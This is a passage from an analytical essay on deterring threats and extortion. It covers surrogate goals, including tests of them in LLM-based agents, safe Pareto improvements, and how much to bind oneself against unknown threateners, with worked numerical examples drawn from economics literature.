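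A threatener who believes in the surrogate goal may still threaten both death and the sphere to put more pressure on the target, even if the target cares more about the sphere. Baumann suggests a surrogate harm with no upper limit, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead. The surrogate harm also needs to be separate from the original one. If the target's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals.

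Adopting the surrogate should also make threats neither more nor less attractive. Death threats are illegal but making a platinum sphere is legal, so the surrogate might attract more extorters. If it made extortion less profitable, threateners might punish targets for adopting it, and they would do so by harming something the targets already cared about. Even a well-chosen surrogate can become unsuitable later, for example if new mining methods make platinum cheap.

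Baumann considers what happens when several people adopt surrogate goals. Suppose a woman's surrogate goal is to prevent a certain sphere from being made, and her relatives choose unrelated goals. A threat to make the sphere frightens only her, while a threat to kill her frightens the whole family, so an extorter may prefer the death threat. If they all choose the same surrogate goal, a threat meant for one of them affects everyone, including people who would have cared little about the original threat.

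The new goal may not last, either. Someone who truly cares about platinum spheres has the same reason to protect them from threats as she once had to protect her life, so she might adopt another surrogate. She might also try to remove the goal. She could prevent this by binding herself not to change her goals again, but that would be a mistake if she later discovered a good reason to change them. According to Baumann, an updateless agent wouldn't need to bind itself, because it would take threats against the surrogate seriously if that were the best policy.

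### Tests with language models

A language model may not be able to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to do real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes a test using 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. The researchers compared how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat before any change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards.

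The simplest of the three main approaches was to explain surrogate goals in the instructions. Another was to fine-tune the model on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in.

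Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original responses, with the three-prompt method a close second and plain instructions far behind. The three-prompt method had the smallest side effects, changing the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5% in other scenarios where a model could stop money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. Fine-tuning changed their behaviour in these scenarios by about 9%. Plain instructions changed it by more than 10% when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

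During the preparations, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied behaviour. A model that always refuses passes the test automatically, because it treats both kinds of threat alike. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on something the target had no reason to mind. Such a model might concede to almost anything if its owner gave it a surrogate goal.

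The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The more important limitation is that no threatener took part, so the experiment measured whether a target responded the same way to both threats, but not whether a threatener would choose the harmless one.

### Improvements that don't depend on who would win

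A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the people involved can be sure of this without predicting how they would have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. A country that sends troops can overrun one that doesn't, so both raise armies, and if both claim the desert they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead instruct their commissions to raise no troops and send only their leaders to make any claim. They would also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war.

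The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should claim or retreat without armies just as they would have with them. The only difference is that where both would have gone to war, their leaders now disagree in the desert without fighting. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

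Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The countries don't have to estimate the chance of war or decide who deserves the desert. By contrast, someone choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5 has to predict how they would play, as *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains.

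The improvement can be partial. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyse a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede outright, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for him, but the option is useful in an agreement. In the agreement, both players write down "dare" or "swerve", reveal their choices, and then carry out actions and payments they agreed on in advance.

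| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes, and the first receives 8 and hands back 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so both players have the same incentives as before. The agreement can't remove the crash completely, because the players would write "dare" more often if it became harmless.

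Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider selling the risk to an outside investor. Under this scheme, players in an ordinary game of Chicken with the same payoffs would never crash. If both wrote "dare", they would take a good outcome worth 6 in total and pay the investor 24, so each would still lose 9. An investor who thinks each player has a one in six chance of daring would pay two thirds of a unit for the right to that payment, and the players would share this money whatever happened. The scheme works only if the parties can pay for everything they stand to lose, which rules out most kidnappings.

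### Why the parties might not agree to one

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another kind of safe Pareto improvement, called *renegotiation*, in which the parties keep their demands but agree on a less harmful outcome if those demands conflict. In its example, two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI system. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each adds a clause under which, if the other has a similar clause and their demands conflict, both will try to take over without using the device. Alternatively, they could simulate a war between them and accept the result.

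*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that use computer programs to make such conditional commitments. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and the resulting fallback leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. For instance, if a threatener demanded 10 and threatened a harm of 100, a target that refused might destroy 10 of its own wealth, and the threatener would receive nothing but would not carry out the threat. The target would lose no more than by conceding, and the threatener would avoid the loss it would take by carrying out the threat.

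But sparing the threatener the cost of carrying out his threat also weakens deterrence. If a fallback saved Alice the $500 it costs her to press the button, Bob would have to be more than 95% likely to refuse, instead of 63%, to deter her. A surrogate goal doesn't have this drawback, because a threatener who is refused still has to burn his money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a general problem, comparable to insured people taking more risks. It considers two conditions that might reassure an agent's counterpart. The first is that the agent demands the same amount whether or not the counterpart joins the arrangement, and the second is that it demands no more than it would have if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the counterpart wouldn't join, meets only the first condition.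 The group hasn't settled whether meeting only the first is enough.

Each side also has to believe that the other will keep its word. In renegotiation, an agent may need to check what its counterpart would have done without renegotiation, which is harder than checking what it did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Such commitments might suit firms and governments that can't read each other's intentions but can inspect records.

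The parties may also favour different safe improvements and end up bargaining over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting players make side payments in agreements like the one for Chicken made safe improvements much more common and much larger. It also tended to make the choice among them more contentious, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

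All of these arrangements require the threatener's participation, or at least his attention. A captor bent on revenge won't accept a simulated killing, and nobody can renegotiate with a timer whose maker has left. The arrangements are most useful against calculating threateners who might otherwise commit themselves before learning that the target refuses, provided these threateners hear of the arrangement in time.

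The target's earlier commitments can also stop it from limiting the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems or their developers will hastily adopt crude commitments that rule out safe improvements later. A policy of never giving up anything under threat could be one of them, because a target bound by it couldn't destroy 10 units of its wealth to avoid losing 100, even if the threatener gained nothing from the destruction.

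## How much binding is worth when the threateners are unknown

A court order that freezes a family's money protects the family from calculating kidnappers but puts it in greater danger from all others. The family must decide whether to seek the order before it knows which kind of kidnapper it will face.

### What binding adds

The *value of binding* is what a target saves because some threateners stay away only when it can't yield, minus the extra harm it suffers from the rest when yielding would have been better. Let w be the fraction of potential threateners who would threaten the target if it stayed free to yield, and u, as before, the fraction who threaten it even though it will refuse. If the target would in fact pay when free to, binding is worth

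(w − u) × c − u × (e × h − c)

for each potential threatener. This formula and the calculations about threats below are simple arithmetic from the earlier definitions, not published results.

Some targets would refuse even without binding, and for them the value is different. With a demand of 10, a harm of 100, certain execution and u at 5%, the average losses per potential threatener are:

| What the target would do if free to yield | Share who would threaten it | Loss if free | Loss if bound | Value of binding |
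|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, and everyone knows it | 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay, but most threateners expect a refusal | 20% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Refuse, but some threateners doubt it | 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Refuse, and everyone believes it | 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Binding is worth most to a target that would refuse anyway but hasn't convinced everyone, because it gives up no concession that it would have made. A target that everyone already expects to refuse gains nothing from binding, and is worse off if it secretly planned to give in to the few who threatened it anyway. That plan is hard to keep secret, since every threatener it gives in to can tell others. Once more than half of the potential threateners knew about the plan, binding would be the better choice.

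Most binding works through a penalty for yielding, which can vary in size. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the penalty for breaking a commitment as a key reason governments avoid strong ones.

For a target, though, a weak penalty can be worse than none. If the target forfeits 60 whenever it pays, it loses 70 by meeting a demand of 10. That is still less than a harm of 100, so it pays. Every threatener who can work this out makes the threat, and the target loses 70 each time instead of 10. The penalty deters them only if it is above 90. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that commitment devices leave their users worse off in some outcomes, and with a penalty too weak to deter, this happens every time the target pays.

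### Learning before binding

Suppose the target doesn't know u and thinks it equally likely to be 2% or 30%. With the same demand and harm, a target that binds itself to refuse loses 2 per potential threatener if u is 2% and 30 if u is 30%, for an average of 16. A target that always concedes loses 10. If the target could learn u before choosing, it would refuse at 2% and concede at 30%, for an average loss of 6. Compared with always conceding, learning u saves the target 4 per potential threatener, or 400 if it expects 100 of them.

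A target that concedes can't tell from the number of threats it receives how many threateners a refusal would have deterred, because they threaten it along with those who can't be deterred. To find out, it has to study what happened to similar targets that refused, or try refusing for a while itself.

*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) analyses the value of waiting by treating a commitment as an irreversible investment. In its model, a government decides each year whether to promise zero inflation for ever or keep its freedom to respond to economic shocks. If it could choose only once, the promise would be better whatever the size of the current shock. When it can also make the promise later, keeping its freedom is better in about 30% of years. That share rises to about 35% if the variance of the shocks is a tenth higher.

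Uncertainty should make it more valuable for targets to keep their choice open, as the general result holds, but the model is a poor guide to how long they should wait before committing. Its shocks are independent from year to year, so a bad year doesn't help predict the next, and the government has only about one chance in 400 of going five years without committing. A target is trying to learn something more lasting, which is a reason to wait longer. But many threateners come only because a target hasn't committed itself, whereas the government's shocks arrive either way, and that is a reason for a target to commit sooner.

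Waiting therefore causes losses of its own. Suppose the target thinks there is an 80% chance that u is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. On average, it loses 7.6 per potential threatener if it binds itself at once and 3.6 if it knows u before choosing. If it has to concede to everyone while it finds out, waiting is better only if it learns the answer before about 62 of its 100 potential threateners have made their threats. Announcing a date for the decision could make this worse. Threateners who expected the target to bind itself in a year would have a reason to act sooner, and if all 100 did, the target would lose 1,000 and have nobody left to deter.

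A similar objection to the argument about commitment races is that committing gives up future options, so an agent that really can bind itself should hesitate far more than a person who can break an oath. The reply is that competition still pushes everyone to commit earlier than would be best for them all.

A target can make waiting less risky by deterring threats in other ways in the meantime. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She then won't threaten him if she thinks he is more than about 27% likely to refuse, compared with 63% before, so he needs much less binding to deter her. If she presses her button anyway, he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. According to the essay, preparing a counterthreat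 can also look the same as preparing a threat.

### An exception for large threats

A target that wants most of the deterrence without the worst losses might add an *escape clause*, a condition set in advance under which a bound agent may concede. The obvious condition is that the threatened harm is very large.

Suppose there are 100 potential threateners, each of whom would demand 10 and always carry out the threat if refused. Ninety of them can each cause 20 in harm, and the other ten can each cause 1,000. In both groups, 5% are undeterred.

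| Policy | Loss from small threats | Loss from large threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Never concede | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Concede only to large threats | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The escape clause attracts all ten threateners who can do great harm, but paying them costs only 100. Refusing them would cost 500, even though on average only half of targets would meet an undeterred threatener.

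If all the deterrable small threateners can enlarge their threats, the target pays them another 855 and its total loss rises to 1,045. That is slightly more than it would lose by always conceding, because it still refuses the few undeterred threateners whose threats remain small. The clause does worse than never conceding once about 47% of the deterrable small threateners can enlarge their threats.

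The clause also does worse if those who make large threats demand more than 50 each, and someone who can do a harm of 1,000 has good reason to demand more than 10. The two problems reinforce each other. If those who make large threats demand only 20, the clause fails once about 18% of the deterrable small threateners can enlarge their threats.

An escape clause for large threats is therefore safest where great harm is hard to arrange. If a government promised to give in to nuclear threats, few extortionists could obtain a weapon to take advantage of the promise. But a kidnapper who had planned to threaten a longer captivity needs no new equipment to threaten death instead.

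### Rules for savers and central banks

Economists have studied similar exceptions in saving and monetary policy. Many of their models concern shocks that occur regardless of the rule, so only some of their conclusions apply to threats.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider someone who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also discover a real need for the money. Only he can tell how great the need is, so a contract can't make the spending limit depend on it. They ask which choices he should leave open to his later self. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and if the distribution of needs meets certain conditions, no other restriction is needed. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum. Under the same conditions, a spending cap is the best limit on a government inclined to overspend.

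A target resembles this saver if, once threatened, it gives too little weight to the later threats that conceding will attract. By analogy, it might cap what it can concede, and a target that feels little temptation to concede would need little restriction. But a saver's medical bills don't grow just because he allows himself to spend more on them, whereas a threatener who knows the cap can raise his demand to match it. The argument for a cap therefore applies only to threateners whose demands don't depend on it.

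Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showed that the best arrangement may include wasting some money when there are only two possible levels of need. The original paper had ruled this out. Waste can also help in the example with large and small threats. If the target has to destroy slightly more than 10 of its own wealth whenever it concedes, conceding to a small threat costs more than the harm of 20, so it refuses. It still concedes to large threats, and its total loss is about 290. Nobody else has to judge how large a threat is. The arrangement beats never conceding as long as the amount destroyed is below 40.

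The target can avoid even that waste if the person who decides bears the penalty and the rest of the organisation receives it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, makes this point about politicians who devalue a currency. To follow the best rule, they need a penalty that hurts them alone, such as a salary cut that goes to the government's budget, because a penalty that hurts the whole society isn't enough by itself. In the example, a manager's forfeit that went to his firm would bring the combined loss back to 190. A person threatened alone can't divide the loss this way.

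Haubrich and Ritter contrast their model with escape-clause models, including the economist Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model. In hers, a government delegates policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and whom it can remove only at some loss to itself. He does as he prefers in ordinary times, but gives way after an extreme shock because the government would otherwise remove him. A family could similarly put its money under the control of a trustee who hates paying ransoms and whom it could replace only at some expense.

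Obstfeld's main result is a warning about all such clauses. It is closer to the problem of threats because other people react to the rule. In his model, a government has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue in an emergency, though doing so hurts it politically. Workers agree their wages in advance, and if they expect a devaluation, they ask for more. Higher wages reduce employment, which gives the government a stronger reason to devalue.

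Invented figures show how expecting a devaluation can bring one about. Employment is always 1 unit too low, and the government devalues only when the shortfall reaches 3. If workers expect no devaluation, a shock of 2 is needed to cause one. If they expect one and have already set higher wages to allow for it, adding 1 to the shortfall, a shock of 1 is enough. In Obstfeld's model, the same clause with the same political penalty can work as intended or produce results far worse than an exchange rate that nobody can change. Unemployment can stay high even in periods without a devaluation.

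In the same way, an escape clause for large threats gives people a reason to make large threats. A target will therefore underestimate how often it will use the clause if it bases its estimate on the threats it received before adopting the clause.

### Judges, caps, expiry dates and delays

A target that doesn't know whom it will meet can limit its commitment in several ways, each of which suits different threateners.

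| Form of binding | Threateners it handles best | How others can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Full binding | Calculating ones who learn of it in time | Someone who wants a pretext for the harm can count on a refusal |
| Escape clause with an outside judge | Undeterred ones who can do rare, severe harm | Arrange a threat that meets the condition, or put pressure on the judge |
| Cap on concessions | Undeterred ones with small, fixed demands | Demand exactly as much as the cap allows |
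| Expiry date | A group that proves harder to deter than the target expected | Hold the threat open until the commitment lapses |
| Delay before commitments bind | Ones who committed without knowing of the target's commitment | Publish first, or commit somewhere else |

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) works out when an outside judge is worth paying for. A typical case is a division manager who knows more than headquarters about a project but always wants a bigger budget. He can spend freely up to a limit or ask for an audit, which costs money but reveals the truth and gets him the amount the project deserves. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best possible arrangement. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar structure in which governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap but must prove special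 circumstances to go above it.

If audits are more expensive, headquarters may prefer to check only medium-sized requests and let some larger ones through unchecked. Applying that part of the result to threats would be dangerous, because it would give threateners a reason to make their threats as large as possible. In the example with large and small threats, the target would have to check all ten large ones, and the clause would still do better than never conceding if each check cost less than 40.

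Halac and Yared assume that an audit reveals everything relevant. A judge who checked only the size of a threat would catch a kidnapper who was bluffing about his bomb, but would approve a payment to one who had built a bigger bomb to qualify. The judge also has to ask whether the danger would exist without the clause, and so again faces the difficulty of recognising threateners who imitate undeterred ones.

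Germany's fiscal rule has a condition of roughly this kind. Until 2010, Halac and Yared report, the government could exceed its borrowing limit if the economy was out of balance. The newer rule requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside the government's control and has a major effect on its finances. Parliament must also approve the exception and a plan for paying off the extra debt. The comparison is imperfect because people do make threats in response to a target saying when it will pay, whereas natural disasters don't depend on the fiscal rule. The judge must also decide quickly. A committee that met weekly might have met too late to help a victim of the Jigsaw program, which deleted everything after 72 hours.

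Simple conditions are easier for outsiders to check. Haubrich and Ritter discuss an interpretation of the gold standard as a rule that governments could suspend during wars and financial panics, which everyone could see. A more elaborate rule might have suited more situations, but the public would have found it harder to tell whether a government was following it. The target of a threat faces the same tradeoff. Outsiders can easily check a rule such as "We will pay only to save a life", but threateners can easily exploit it. A clause that lists the signs of a genuinely undeterred threatener is harder to exploit, but it leaves outsiders unsure what the target will do.

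A cap on concessions helps with rising demands only if undeterred threateners keep their demands within it. Suppose the target concedes to large threats but never gives up more than 20. If all the threateners who can do a harm of 1,000 demand 20, the target loses 290, compared with 590 if it never concedes. But the undeterred ones may insist on more than 20. The target then refuses them and suffers the 500 in harm that the clause was meant to prevent. It also concedes 190 to calculating threateners who would otherwise have stayed away, which brings its total loss to 780.

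Expiry dates are more useful because they let a target learn from refusing. The earlier target thinks u is equally likely to be 2% or 30% and expects 100 potential threateners, each with a demand of 10 and a harm of 100. It binds itself for long enough to cover the first ten. If nobody threatens it in that time, it renews the commitment for good; otherwise it lets the commitment lapse and concedes from then on. Its expected loss is about 790, compared with 1,000 if it always conceded, 1,600 if it bound itself permanently at the start and 600 if it knew u from the beginning.

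This works only if threateners believe in the commitment while it lasts and don't know what would end it. If a gang made a threat whenever nobody else had, just to spoil the trial, the target would always end up conceding and would lose about 1,100 in total. Threateners could also wait for the commitment to expire. A kidnapper who takes a hostage a week before the expiry date need only hold him for eight days, so the commitment should still cover any threat that began before it expired.

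A target that can renew or drop its commitment shouldn't switch at the first sign of trouble either. In a second version of their model, Haubrich and Ritter impose a penalty on the government both for entering a commitment and for leaving it. The government then keeps an existing rule in some conditions where it wouldn't adopt a new one. Raising the penalty for leaving hardly affects when it commits, because it seldom expects to leave. That last result wouldn't hold for a target that thought ruinous threats from undeterred people were likely.

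Another proposal, meant for commitment races, would delay when commitments become binding. Parties would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a cryptocurrency network, that records their order. Each commitment would stay tentative for a fixed period, and its maker could then keep or withdraw it. A party that published later could make its decision depend on the earlier party's, but not the other way round. Decisions would stay sealed until the period ended, so that no party could gain by proving early that it would keep its commitment.

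Suppose two drivers each lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. One driver commits to going straight, and a second later the other does the same without having seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the proposal, the later driver can file a sealed decision to withdraw if the earlier one doesn't, so he loses 20 instead of 100. The extra time may also help them find a better outcome. For example, he could offer to stop, publicly admit that she is the braver driver and pay her 1, if she stops too. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose only 1. A further rule would let her make her decision depend on that later offer.

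Under the system, the later party is supposed to give way, so targets and threateners would still race to publish first. Someone who wanted a reputation for ruthlessness might also keep his commitment despite publishing second. Or he might announce his decision openly and have a reliable agent file it under seal, defeating the purpose of the seal.

The proposal's greatest difficulty is getting people to use the shared system at all, since a threatener can commit without it, for example by setting a timer on a bomb. The system would have to be easier to use or more convincing than other ways of committing, and its users might have to punish anyone who committed elsewhere.
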